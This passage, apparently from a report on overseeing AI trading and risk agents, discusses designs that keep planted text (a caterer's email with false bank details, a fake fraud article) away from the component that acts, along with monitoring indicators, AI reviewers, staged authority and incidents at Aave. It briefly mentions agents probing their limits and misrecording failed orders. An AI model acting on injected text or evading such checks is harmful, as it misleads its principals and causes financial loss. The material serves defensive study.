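The two people applied the checklist consistently. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was 0.89. But the comparison with the code shows that a paper is a poor guide to the software a principal would install. The code scored better than the paper in 21 of the 24 mismatches, in 10 of those 21 because it couldn't trade at all. The code ratings aren't fully independent, because the AI model that audited the code had seen the papers' ratings.

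The review is therefore more reliable about whether the code contains a hard limit, which anyone can check, than about which design is safest. Its sample also omits some agents published only at finance or language-technology conferences.

### Separating reading, deciding and executing

A developer can make it harder for outside text to act as an instruction by keeping it away from the part of the system that chooses actions. *Twin Agent* (2026) describes a basic arrangement in which one model reads untrusted text but can't take important actions, another can take those actions but never sees the text, and conventional software connects the two. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) gives the example of an isolated model that summarises emails for another model to send on. An email can't make the system send a message, but it can still cause a wrong summary.

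*Trident* applies this separation to the caterer's email. Before the agent opens the email, one model writes the rules for the task. A second model reads the email and answers fixed questions, such as whether it contains an invoice. A third model plans the task and sees those answers but not the email. Conventional software checks every action against the rules. It allows a payment only to one of three suppliers on file, using the account number in the company's own records, so the planted bank details have no effect.

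The amount is still a weak point because there is no trusted record of what the caterer is owed. The software can only cap the payment at $5,000. If the true invoice is for $2,400, a false figure in the email could cause an overpayment of up to $2,600, though the money would go to a known supplier.

*Trident* also limits how much the planning model can learn from outside text. Three yes-or-no answers have 2³ = 8 possible combinations, so an attacker who controls all three can choose among at most eight courses of action. The general bound is 2^(β+σ), where β is the number of bits the answers can carry and σ is the number of bits carried by other signals, such as a rejected request. The paper includes a computer-checked proof of this bound.

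A trading agent can lose a lot of money by acting on a single yes-or-no answer. Suppose the planning model receives only a yes or no on whether an article reports accounting fraud, and sells a $5m position if the answer is yes. Someone who plants a fake article can trigger the sale of the whole position, though nothing else. Separating instructions from information prevents the agent from following orders in the article, but the agent can still act on the article's false claims, and the possible loss depends on the size of the position.

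Separation also makes agents less useful. On a benchmark of 45 tasks that require reading outside text, *Trident* completed only 54% to 74% under attack, depending on the model, although this was better on average than the other defences tested. When a person could review actions that the rules didn't cover, no attacks succeeded, but frequent approval requests can wear reviewers down.

Some stricter designs fix the whole plan before the agent reads anything. *Twin Agent* points out that these designs are less suitable for long tasks in which the agent must keep responding to what it finds. An agent that trades on news has to do this all day.

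The software's checks can also fail if the records they use are wrong. Someone who can edit the supplier file can redirect a payment, much as Kerviel's false entries satisfied the checks at Société Générale. Separation would not have helped Lobstar Wilde either, because it misread a correct balance from its own wallet.

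## Supervising the agent and changing its authority

Hard limits can block an order that the mandate forbids, but they can't detect when the mandate no longer suits the market, or when an agent has moved from its approved strategy to another one within its limits. A human supervisor has to handle both problems, usually without time to approve every order.

### What a supervisor can usefully do

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three ways a person can oversee software. A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall results. The paper recommends combining them according to the stakes.

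| Task | When | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Set the mandate | Before trading | US shares only, $5m in total |
| Approve strategies | Before each new strategy or material change | Buy shares that fall 5% in a day and sell within ten days |
| Authorise exceptional actions | One at a time | An order above $1m, or an asset not on the list |
| Watch for departures | Every day, with automatic alerts | The agent holds shares for a month |
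| Investigate | After an alert or an unexplained result | Compare the prompt and model in use with the approved ones |
| Stop trading | On reasonable suspicion | Use the kill switch, then decide what to do with open positions |

Approving a strategy matters more than approving a trade, because one strategy approval can cover thousands of orders. *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), a CFA Institute opinion article, argues that risk managers should ask what the system may do next as well as what has already happened. A specific strategy also lets people tell when the agent has departed from it, which nobody can do if the agent was told to "find good opportunities."

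The supervisor must be available when the agent trades. Crypto markets never close, so a firm that lets an agent trade all night needs someone on duty with the authority to stop it.

### How many trades a person can review

The share of trades that a reviewer can examine is:

share reviewed = minutes available ÷ (trades per day × minutes per review)

Suppose an agent makes 400 trades a day and properly reviewing each one takes three minutes. Reviewing them all would take 20 hours. A person with five hours for the job can review 100 trades, or 25% of them.

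| Trades per day | Minutes per review | Hours needed | Share reviewed in five hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 5 | 100% |
| 400 | 3 | 20 | 25% |
| 400 | 1 | 6.7 | 75% |
| 5,000 | 3 | 250 | 2% |

One-minute reviews triple the share of trades reviewed, but a minute may be enough to check only the asset and the amount, not the reason for the trade.

The choice of trades to review also matters. If eight of the 400 are harmful, a random 25% will contain two of them on average. Software can instead select the largest and most unusual orders. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) found that sending more actions to a reviewer can make a system less safe, because tired people start approving without looking. For example, a reviewer who sees 40 selected orders, including six of the eight harmful ones, and catches 90% of those six will stop about five. If the same person reviews all 400 orders and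 catches only 30% of the harmful ones, they will stop about two.

Approval also takes time. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a trading agent that ran on a simulated brokerage account at live prices and proposed changes to its own strategies each night. In the first two and a half weeks, the operator decided on six proposals, taking a median of 8.8 hours and up to 80.7 hours over a weekend. Such delays are acceptable for a change of strategy, but an order that waits nine hours may execute at a price the agent never considered. AllPath's approval screen therefore shows how far the price has moved since the proposal.

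*Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) examined 26 language-model systems for trading options, which are risky contracts giving the right to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price. Seventeen could trade without a mandatory human step, and only three required human approval of every order in all configurations.

Requiring a customer to approve each order doesn't cap losses. Two brokers' products required this approval but still allowed trades with unlimited possible losses. If an agent sells someone the right to buy a share at $50 without owning the share, and the price reaches $200, the customer loses $150 minus the fee received for the option. The loss grows with the share price and has no upper limit. A customer might well approve such a trade if the approval screen shows only the fee.

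### Why people miss an agent's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output too much and check it too little. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 1999 study in which university students in a simple flight simulation followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. In a later study, dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer.

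More recent studies of AI agents found similar problems. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. They missed small errors with large effects when they were shown the usual list of the agent's steps. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were also confident while missing defects. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a specific fault.

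None of these studies involved trading, where a reviewer may know the market well and have money at stake. But trading also gives a reviewer less feedback, since a bad order can still make a profit. Practice may not help either. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing software erodes the skills that oversight requires. A supervisor who hasn't traded for three years may struggle to take over during a market crash.

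A firm can measure its reviewers' performance by adding fake bad orders to the queue and using software to keep them from reaching the market. If a reviewer approves eight of 20 fake orders, the catch rate is 60%, and the firm shouldn't count on that person to stop every serious mistake. An approval rate alone is harder to interpret. AllPath's operator approved 53 of the 54 strategy changes he ruled on through a chat channel in the following five weeks, which could mean that the proposals were good, that he had asked for them or that he was paying little attention.

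### What to watch apart from profit

| Indicator | Example of a warning | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Use of limits | Position above 90% of its cap for most of the day, up from an hour | The agent treats the cap as a target |
| Rejected orders | 40 a day instead of three | The agent is testing its limits or miscalculating sizes |
| Position size after losses | $200,000 after a loss, $100,000 after a gain | The agent is trying to win the money back |
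| Departures from the strategy | Shares held for 30 days instead of ten | Someone changed the model, prompt or data |
| Disabled controls | A stop-loss that isn't running | A configuration change or software fault |
| Agent's record against the broker's | A position that appears in only one of them | A failed order that the agent recorded as placed |

Supervisors can use these indicators to detect a danger while the account is still making money. Suppose an agent has an even chance of gaining or losing 2% on each trade. It starts with a $100,000 position and doubles the size after every loss. Each win recovers the earlier losses and adds $2,000, so the account seems to grow steadily. Then five losses in a row cost $62,000, compared with $10,000 at a constant size. A supervisor who compared position sizes after wins and losses could have seen the problem after the first few trades.

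Some warnings have innocent explanations. For example, an agent may approach its cap more often because the account has grown while the cap has stayed the same. The supervisor should investigate before deciding that the agent has misbehaved, but can suspend its trading in the meantime.

AllPath shows why disabled controls and mismatched records need their own checks. Four strategies stayed in draft status for days, so the system never activated their stop-losses, but every screen showed them as normal. In another incident, the broker's system returned a success message without an order number. AllPath recorded the orders as submitted and used up five trading rules on trades that never existed. The operator found both faults by hand. AllPath now shows a "not monitored" label to prevent the first fault, and a daily comparison with the broker's list of orders would have caught the second.

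A limit can also be active but have no effect. One AllPath strategy expressed its target position as a decimal, 0.2 for 20% of the account, while its caps used percentages. The software read "below 12" as below 1,200% of the account, so the cap could never restrict the position. The agent found this mistake in its nightly review, and the operator approved the correction. A supervisor who tracked how much of each limit was in use could also have noticed it, because a 20% position would have registered as less than 2% of the cap.

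### When one AI model reviews another

A firm that can't hire enough reviewers might ask a second AI agent to check the first. CFA Institute's *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (2026), another opinion article, warns that reviewer agents tend to endorse the work they check, particularly if they use the same underlying model as the agent that produced it. It adds that using more reviewer agents makes agreement faster but not more accurate. The papers it cites only partly support these claims.

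In *Collaboration Dynamics and Reliability Challenges of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Tian and Zhang (2024) ran 1,120 trials in which agents wrote and checked engineering code. One agent criticised the code, and another was told to challenge the critic. On the simplest task, the challenger agreed with the critic in 39 of 43 responses. It also endorsed 14 of the critic's 16 wrong diagnoses. Tian and Zhang counted a diagnosis as wrong when the critic found a fault in working code, so the challenger was agreeing with mistaken criticism rather than approving bad work.

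| Claim in the article | Work cited | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers endorse the work they check | Tian and Zhang; Roig | Partial: one reviewer endorsed another's criticism |
| A shared model makes this worse | Tian and Zhang; Roig | A conjecture, since every agent used GPT-3.5-Turbo |
| More reviewers agree faster, not more accurately | Reid and colleagues | An argument with invented examples, not an experiment |

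*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) analysed 900 runs of single agents working with files, spreadsheets and databases, so it isn't evidence about reviewers. Reid and colleagues wrote *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). Tian and Zhang's own results would have supported the third claim better, because extra reviewers with the same role lowered success rates and led to premature agreement.

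Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested the effect of a shared model directly by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by a Claude model. Two reviews by the same Claude model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by the strongest other model, GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from a more capable reviewer rather than from the difference between models. A cheaper model from another company did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

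Even the mixed pair missed 43% of the errors, so a firm shouldn't treat two approvals by AI models as proof that a trade is safe. Letting the reviewers talk to each other may make their judgments worse. *Decomposing Sycophancy, Fragility, Consensus Collapse, and Cost* found that debate among ten copies of a model often produced worse answers to hard questions than one copy working alone. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) found that debate can also lower accuracy when the models differ, even if the stronger ones are in the majority.

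It is safer for each AI reviewer to record its answer before seeing the others'. Reviewers should also be asked questions whose answers software can check, such as "Does this order take the position above $5m?" rather than "Is this a sensible trade?" But conventional code can answer the first question without a language model, so AI reviewers are more useful for finding possible problems in an agent's reasoning and sending them to a person.

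### Increasing authority in stages

A principal can start an agent in simulation and give it more money to manage as evidence accumulates. The principal should set the criteria for each increase beforehand, because it is tempting to excuse a broken limit after a profitable quarter.

| Stage | Capital | Criteria for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | None | 300 varied trades without a breach; correct response to planted faults |
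| Small capital | $10,000 | 300 more trades without a breach; daily match with the broker's records; costs at most 25% above simulation |
| Larger capital | $50,000 | The same, over at least six months that include volatile markets |
| Full mandate | $200,000 | A yearly review, and new tests after any change of model, prompt or tools |

Profit is not one of the criteria because it takes too long to tell whether it came from skill or luck. If a firm tries 16 agents with no skill, and each has an even chance of making money in any quarter, on average one of them will make money four quarters in a row. The principal can still set a loss budget for each stage, and should have some reason to expect a profit before committing $200,000.

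*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) points out that success in simulation supports claims that an agent follows its limits, but not claims about live trading costs or partly filled orders. The small-capital stage tests those costs and fills, but only for small orders. An agent that buys $1,000 of a thinly traded share without moving the price may move it a lot when it buys $20,000.

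Shajari also recommends widening each kind of authority separately. An agent that has traded large companies' shares well might receive more capital for that strategy but still not be allowed to borrow or trade options. A serious breach should send the agent back at least one stage immediately, even if the breach made money.

Large increases in an agent's capital make its later results matter far more than its earlier ones. Suppose an agent gains 20% on $10,000, then loses 5% after the principal raises its capital to $200,000. Its combined return is still 14%, because 1.20 × 0.95 = 1.14. But the principal has gained $2,000 and lost $10,000, a net loss of $8,000.

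### Drawdown rules at multi-manager hedge funds

A multi-manager hedge fund divides its capital among many teams that trade separately, and it cuts or withdraws a team's capital if the team loses too much. These funds rarely publish their exact rules, but they typically halve a team's capital after a loss of about 5% and withdraw the rest at about 7.5% to 10%.

Suppose a manager loses $5m of $100m and the fund then halves the remaining $95m. The manager must earn 10.5% on $47.5m to recover the loss. Halving the capital slows the recovery but lets the manager keep trading. Withdrawing all of it would prevent further losses by that manager but also rule out a recovery.

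The rule's effect also depends on whether it measures losses from the starting capital or from the account's highest value so far. The table compares two managers whose annual results both have a standard deviation of 5% of starting capital. The skilled manager averages a 5% gain a year (a Sharpe ratio of 1), and the unskilled manager averages zero. The probabilities assume that results follow a bell curve, each day is independent and position sizes stay the same.

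| Loss that triggers the rule within a year | Skilled manager | Unskilled manager |
|---|---|---|
| 5% below the starting capital | 9% | 32% |
| 5% of starting capital below the peak | 33% | 63% |
| 7.5% of starting capital below the peak | 7% | 27% |

With the second rule, a third of skilled managers would have their capital cut in their first year through bad luck, while more than a third of unskilled ones would avoid a cut. A drawdown rule responds to luck because it uses only the account's value. It doesn't distinguish a manager who followed an approved strategy from one who ignored every limit, so it does nothing if the second manager makes money.

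The rule is still useful because it limits losses before anyone has established their cause. A principal could cut a trading agent's capital automatically, then investigate before deciding whether to restore it. If the agent followed its rules and the loss was within the range expected beforehand, there is a good case for restoring the capital. If the agent broke its rules, the principal should withdraw the agent's authority even if it made money.

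AllPath uses a drawdown to change who approves decisions instead of how much capital the agent has. In the final five weeks of the study, the agent's nightly strategy changes took effect without approval. If the account had fallen too far below its peak, every change would have needed approval until a person reset the system. The account never fell that far, so the study doesn't show whether this would have helped. The agent made 56 revisions that added 19 rules. The operator reviewed the changes later and removed 11 of those rules after a median of eight days. With real money, eight days could be long enough for a bad rule to cause a large loss.

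### Authority that falls when the evidence weakens

Shajari's main proposal, from November 2026, is continuous authorisation. The principal sets a ceiling on the agent's authority, and software repeatedly calculates how much of it current evidence justifies. In simplified form:

current authority = what the policy allows, given the evidence that is valid and applicable

current authority ≤ the principal's ceiling

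Evidence is valid if it is authentic and up to date, and applicable if it was obtained under conditions like the current ones. A test of an agent in calm markets remains valid during a crash but is no longer applicable. The policy specifies how much authority the agent keeps when its evidence is no longer valid or applicable. Better evidence can restore authority up to the ceiling, which only the principal can raise.

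In Shajari's worked case, the model, prompt and tools stay the same while the market changes.

| | Normal market | Unfamiliar market | Normal market again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal's ceiling | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Largest order | $10,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Permission | Place live orders alone | Propose simulated orders for human approval | Place live orders alone |
| Authority version | 1 | 2 | 3 |

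Each change in the agent's authority creates a new version number, and every order carries the number in force when it was authorised. If the market changes and version 2 takes effect before an order authorised under version 1 reaches the final check, the software rejects the order. Once a broker has accepted an order, however, changing the agent's authority can't undo it.

Shajari ran 48 trading tests with a simulated broker. Replacing the model reduced the agent's authority, while changing an irrelevant setting, the colour theme of a dashboard, had no effect on it. Given the same evidence about the unfamiliar market, a second policy still allowed live orders of up to $5,000. An outdated order never reached the broker. The results show that the software followed its rules in these cases, but they don't show that the rules prevent losses. Shajari didn't test gradual increases in authority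 from a low starting level or connect the system to a real broker.

The tests also gave the software the market change directly, so they don't show whether it could recognise a crisis itself. If it mistakes a crash for normal conditions, the agent keeps its full authority, much as JPMorgan's faulty model let the bank hold too large a position. The principal therefore still needs fixed limits on the agent.

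Restricting the agent to simulated orders would leave it unable to sell what it holds, as would a loss limit that blocks every order. AllPath avoids a similar problem by exempting orders that close options positions from caps on order value. A continuous system could likewise allow orders that reduce risk, or assign the sale to a person. It could also require a waiting period before restoring authority, so that the agent's permissions don't switch on and off all day when the market is near the threshold.

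### How good results widen an agent's authority

Supervisors often face more pressure to widen an agent's authority than to reduce it. *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* uses the term "governance drift" for the gradual expansion of autonomy without matching oversight. For example, a firm might widen a limit because staff keep approving exceptions to it, then never tighten it again. *Useful Is Not Governable*, a blog post by meelod, describes an assistant that gains access to a database, then a new tool. Eventually someone automates the final click because doing it by hand seems inefficient.

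Small increases in an agent's authority compound quickly. If a supervisor raises the agent's position limit by 20% after each good month, 12 good months turn a $1m limit into $8.9m. Each increase looks modest compared with the previous limit, so the limit can grow nearly ninefold without anyone having decided that the agent should control that much money.

The CFA Institute article presents Two Sigma as a textbook case of governance drift, but the example doesn't fit well. An employee there made unauthorised changes to trading models through a weakness that managers already knew about. That was a failure to control access, not a gradual increase in an agent's authority after good results. The article's account of drift is plausible, but it gives no evidence of how often drift happens.

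A principal can limit drift by comparing each proposed increase with the original mandate as well as with last month's limit. In the example, a rule requiring a full review once the limit has doubled would apply at the fourth increase, which would take the limit to $2.07m. The review should also cover changes that don't raise the limit, such as new data sources, fewer approvals and longer trading hours. If nobody can explain why the agent still needs a permission, the principal should remove it, even if the agent has never misused it.

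## Agents that act as the risk manager

A position limit can stop a trading agent that misjudges a stock, but when a risk agent sets the limit and misjudges the market, the limit itself may be wrong. If the agent underestimates the danger, it can set the limit too loosely, with the same effect as the faulty VaR model in the London Whale case. It can also overestimate the danger and sell positions that the principal had good reason to keep.

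When an agent acts as the risk manager, it is harder to separate prediction loss from control loss. Suppose the agent sells because it forecasts a crash that never comes. If its mandate allowed it to sell on such forecasts, and tests had shown them to be reasonably reliable, the control worked as designed and the cost of the sale is a prediction loss. If nobody had tested the forecasts, letting them trigger a sale was a design failure.

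### Acting wrongly and failing to act

Suppose a borrower has deposited tokens worth $1,000,000 as collateral and owes $930,000. The lender's software permits liquidation once the debt exceeds 95% of the collateral's value, or $950,000 at the current price. An outside trader, called a liquidator, may then repay the debt and take collateral worth 1% more than the repayment.

Now a risk agent reports that the tokens have fallen by 3%. The threshold drops to $921,500, which is less than the debt, so a liquidator repays the $930,000 and takes tokens that the software values at $939,300. If the report is false, those tokens are really worth $939,300 ÷ 0.97, or about $968,400, and the borrower loses about $38,400. That is more than half of the $70,000 that would have been left after repaying the debt.

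If the report was true, the price may keep falling until it is down 10%.

| | False report, price unchanged | True report, price falls 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Agent liquidates | Borrower loses $38,400; lender loses nothing | Borrower keeps $28,500; lender loses nothing |
| Agent waits | Nobody loses | Borrower keeps nothing; lender loses $30,000 |

Failing to act costs the borrower and lender $58,500 between them, compared with $38,400 for acting wrongly. Liquidation therefore gives the better result on average if the chance that the report is true exceeds:

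38,400 ÷ (38,400 + 58,500) ≈ 40%

However, the lender loses nothing from a wrongful liquidation. A lender that considered only its own losses would liquidate even if the report were almost certainly false. The mandate should therefore specify whose losses the risk agent must weigh, especially when it works for one side and has power over the other side's property.

### From margin call to auto-deleveraging

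A margin call is a demand for more collateral after losses have reduced an account's capital. Traditional brokers often give the customer some time to pay, but crypto exchanges usually move straight to liquidation.

*Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives the example of a trader who puts up $1,000 to hold a $10,000 position. A 10% fall would use up the collateral, so the exchange starts to close the position after a 9% fall, which leaves $100 to cover fees and a poor sale price. If the price drops 12% before the exchange can sell, the loss is $1,200 and the account is $200 short. An insurance fund normally pays the difference.

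If the insurance fund runs out, the exchange uses auto-deleveraging, which makes profitable traders cover the shortfall. Suppose the $10,000 position was 100 units bought at $100. Another trader shorted 100 units at the same price and has a $1,200 profit now that the market is at $88. The exchange closes this trader's position at $90 instead of $88, which reduces the profit to $1,000 and covers the missing $200.

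More than 95% of trading in perpetual futures takes place on exchanges that choose whose position to close by multiplying profit by leverage. A position with a 20% gain and leverage of 10 scores 2, while one with a 50% gain and leverage of 2 scores 1, so the exchange would close the highly leveraged position before the more profitable one. This can hurt careful traders, such as a fund that has sold Bitcoin futures to hedge the Bitcoin it owns. Closing the futures leaves the fund exposed to further falls in price, and Seward & Kissel's *Gone in 60 seconds* warns that this can lead to the liquidation of the rest of the portfolio.

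Lending programs on a blockchain also have to update their risk parameters, such as borrowing caps, interest rates and the collateral needed for a loan. Aave, one of these programs, uses a "risk oracle" to calculate new values outside the blockchain. A smart contract called a Risk Agent then checks and applies each update. It checks that the update hasn't expired, that enough time has passed since the last one and that the new value is within a permitted range, according to *Chaos Agents* by Chaos Labs, the risk-management firm that supplied Aave's oracles.

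### The crypto liquidations of 10 October 2025

On 10 October 2025, President Trump announced 100% tariffs on Chinese imports, and crypto prices crashed. Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026) reports that a record $19bn of leveraged positions were wiped out that day. Amberdata's *How 3.21b vanished in 60 seconds* counts $9.89bn over 14 hours, 70% of it within 40 minutes. Both figures measure the size of the positions rather than the money lost. If average leverage was 10, traders had put up about $1.9bn of collateral for the $19bn.

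Binance, the largest crypto exchange, blamed the tariff shock, heavy leverage and a shortage of buyers, and denied that its core trading system had failed, according to Cryptonewz (2026). It did acknowledge that transfers between customers' accounts had slowed down and that its price indices for three tokens had gone wrong. Datawallet's *October 10 (10/10) Explained* dates the slowdown to between 21:18 and 21:51 UTC.

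One of those tokens was USDe, which should stay close to $1. It fell to $0.67 on Binance but stayed within 0.3% of $1 on some exchanges run by smart contracts. At Binance's price, $1m of USDe deposited as collateral would have been valued at $670,000. Many traders pool their collateral across positions. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* explains that this ties the whole portfolio to its weakest asset. A bad price for USDe could therefore force the sale of a trader's Bitcoin.

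Binance says about 75% of the liquidations came before its indices went wrong. The market reached its low at 21:20–21:21, while the three tokens fell severely after 21:36, according to The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025). This timing is good evidence that the index fault didn't start the crash. But the transfer fault began two minutes before the low, so it could have contributed to some of those earlier liquidations by preventing traders from adding collateral in time.

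Most of the losses probably came from wrong predictions by traders who had borrowed too much, but the public figures don't allow a precise split. Binance credited affected users with more than $328m and offered about $600m in total, including its wider relief programme. In a dispute reported in Loke's *What Is October 10th*, the head of OKX, a competing exchange, blamed Binance's marketing for making the crash worse, though both companies have an interest in who is blamed.

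On another exchange, Hyperliquid, auto-deleveraging closed $2.1bn of positions in 12 minutes. Chitra estimates that profitable traders gave up $45.0m to $51.7m more than was needed to cover the shortfall. If so, the control acted at the right time but took too much from those traders. The estimate depends on his choice of benchmark, and he works for Gauntlet, a crypto risk-management firm.

None of these controls needs AI. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) describes auto-deleveraging as a deterministic rule, and Hyperliquid publishes its liquidation logic. Some of the traders may have used AI, but Binance doesn't mention AI as a cause in its explanation.

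### The Aave liquidations of March 2026

On 10 March 2026, a newly approved Risk Agent on Aave applied its first update and caused $26.6m of unnecessary liquidations. Borrowers had used wstETH as collateral. This token represents ether that earns rewards for helping to run the Ethereum network, so its exchange rate against a related token, stETH, rises slowly. Aave caps the rate it will accept, to stop an attacker from inflating the price of wstETH and borrowing too much against it:

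maximum rate = stored rate + permitted growth since the stored date

In *Post-Mortem*, Chaos Labs explained the error. Its software tried to replace the stored rate with the actual rate from seven days earlier, but Aave's smart contract allowed the stored rate to rise by only 3% every three days and placed no such limit on the date.

| | Before the update | Intended | Applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored rate | 1.1572 | 1.2282 | 1.1919 |
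| Stored date | Over a year old | Seven days old | Seven days old |
| Maximum rate | Above the market rate | Above the market rate | 1.1939 |

The old stored rate was low, but the formula added more than a year of growth to it. The update removed most of that growth and raised the stored rate only part of the way to the market rate of about 1.229, so Aave valued the collateral about 2.85% too low.

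Liquidators acted within seconds. *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026), by LlamaRisk, another risk-management firm that works for Aave, counts 47 liquidations in about two minutes. They cost borrowers $1.03m, of which $761,000 was excess collateral and $267,000 was liquidators' bonuses. Consistent with this, Chaos Labs reports that 34 accounts lost about 499 ETH. Every affected borrower had enough collateral immediately before the update, so the whole loss is a control loss. Aave's lenders lost nothing on the loans. About 154 ETH had been recovered by the time of the post-mortem, and Aave's treasury was to cover the rest.

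Chaos Labs called this a configuration error and denied that the design was flawed. LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* points out that the 3% limit was public and never changed, so a simulation would have exposed the error before the update. LlamaRisk wanted the power to approve such updates, which gave it a reason to emphasize the failure, but its argument is convincing. Each part followed its own rules, but the design failed because nobody had planned for the case where one value could change fully and the other only partly.

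There is no public evidence that an AI model was involved. The Risk Agent was a smart contract that applied numbers from other software, and Chaos Labs attributes the error to a mismatch between fixed rules. LlamaRisk couldn't inspect the software that produced the numbers, so outsiders have to rely on Chaos Labs' account.

### A disputed failure to act

A month earlier, another of Chaos Labs' automated systems may have done too little. Aave raises its interest rate steeply when borrowers have taken nearly all the deposits, because lenders can't withdraw money that is out on loan. The system was supposed to make this increase steeper the longer the shortage lasted.

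On 6 February, when borrowers had borrowed 95.4% of the deposited WETH, a form of ether, the system first responded by cutting the extra charge from 8% to 6.5%, according to LlamaRisk's *Retro*. In a second shortage on 14–15 February, borrowing reached 99.85% of deposits, and the system didn't adjust the charge for 43 hours. The highest rate it could charge at the time was 9.18%, compared with 22.45% under the fixed setting it had replaced.

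Chaos Labs replied that the cut was deliberate. It feared that a sudden jump in rates would make borrowers rush to sell, and noted that the shortages caused no bad debts. It also said 8% was a starting point, not a minimum. But the published specification described the starting value as the minimum, so LlamaRisk's reading is more natural. The absence of bad debts doesn't show whether the decision was sound, and nobody can test what higher rates would have done. A risk agent's mandate should therefore state when the agent must act as well as when it may.

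### Who should check a risk agent

| Check | How it works | Relevance to the March 2026 error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewer | Someone outside the provider can cancel an update | LlamaRisk couldn't cancel it |
| Bound on each change | Limits the size and frequency of changes | Covered the rate but not the date |
| Test of the combined result | Software simulates the update first | Would have shown a cap below the market rate |
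| Delay | The update waits before taking effect | Would have given a reviewer time to object |
| Fallback state | A rejected update leaves safe settings in place | The old cap was still above the market rate |
| Human reversal | A person can stop the agent and restore the settings | Took four hours, after two minutes of liquidations |

Like any independent check, a risk agent needs a different model and separate data from the trading agent it limits, and the trading agent must not be able to change its settings. Financial incentives can also compromise independence. Chitra notes that exchanges sometimes keep the profit from liquidations, which gives them a reason to liquidate early.

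Limiting the size of each change doesn't limit how far a parameter can move over time. *[ARFC] Manual Risk Agents (manual AGRS migration)*, a proposal to Aave's users, would let a borrowing cap double every three days. Ten doublings in 30 days could make the cap 1,024 times its original size. A risk agent therefore needs an absolute range for each parameter as well as a limit on each change. LlamaRisk recommends asking, before approval, what would happen if the agent made the most extreme changes its limits permit. For the March update, that review would have had to consider the rate and the date together.

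The safest fallback depends on the parameter. Keeping the last valid price cap would have prevented the March liquidations, but keeping yesterday's borrowing limit could be dangerous in a crash. People must also be able to take over. When Chaos Labs stopped publishing updates in April, LlamaRisk moved the work back to manual handling, where two organisations had to approve each change (LlamaRisk, 2026).

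### When a delay does more harm than an error

The same proposal to Aave's users would delay each update by one day, during which LlamaRisk or another guardian could cancel it. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how often updates are wrong and how often they are urgent.

Suppose one update in 100 is wrong and costs $1m, and reviewers would catch 80% of these errors during the delay. The delay then saves an average of $8,000 per update. If one update in 1,000 is urgent and waiting a day costs $2m, the delay costs an average of $2,000 per update, so it is worth having. If waiting costs $20m, the average cost is $20,000, which is more than the delay saves.

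Liquidations usually can't wait for a person to review them. In Chitra's example, the collateral runs out if the price moves just 1% after the exchange should start selling. If the price is falling by 1% a minute, each minute of delay beyond the first adds $100 to the shortfall on a $10,000 position. Software can still check the price against another source in under a second, and that check would be enough to flag a price of $0.67 for USDe when other exchanges show $1.

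Limiting the size of each change also causes delay. *Risk Agents maintenance proposal* limits changes in the extra interest charge on WETH to 1.5 percentage points every eight hours. Raising the charge from 8% to its old level of 20% would take eight changes over at least 56 hours.

Delays should depend on what an action can do. Aave's proposal exempts an emergency freeze on new deposits and borrowing, because a freeze reduces risk without closing anyone's position. A change that loosens a limit can usually wait. A change that could trigger liquidations should at least pass a simulation first, even if the market is moving too fast for human review.

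After the March error, some Aave users suggested pausing liquidations whenever the cap fell below the market rate. Chaos Labs objected in the follow-up to its *Post-Mortem* that the cap has to be below the market rate during an attack, since its purpose is to reject an inflated price. This is a good objection to a general pause, but the 10 March error differed from an attack because the cap dropped, rather than the market rate jumping. Chaos Labs planned a narrower check that would reject any update setting the cap below the current rate plus a margin for growth.

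### How agents that obey their limits can crash a market

Suppose 50 agents each hold $10m of the same asset. Ten have a stop-loss at a 2% fall, ten at 3%, and so on up to 6%. Every $100m of sales pushes the price down by one percentage point. When bad news causes a 2% fall, the first ten agents sell $100m and the fall reaches 3%. Each round of selling triggers the next ten agents, until all 50 have sold and the price is down 7%.

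Every agent obeyed its limit, and every stop worked as designed. If there had been more buyers, so that $100m of sales moved the price by only half a point, the fall would have ended at 2.5%. A firm can't tell how far the price will fall by looking only at its own agent, because that depends on what the other agents hold and where their stops are.

DX Terminal Pro, the 21-day test with real money, shows that agents using one model can make the same trades at nearly the same time. On the third day, 1,544 of 3,454 active agents, or 45%, bought a token called FEET within one hour. They didn't communicate, but they saw the same market data, and each purchase made the token look more popular. In the largest wave of selling, agents sold another token 438 times, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds between agents.

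Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 sell cascades, defined as at least ten agents selling the same token within ten minutes. But the roughly 300,000 transactions over 21 days average about eight per token every ten minutes, so a busy token could often meet this definition without any agent reacting to another.

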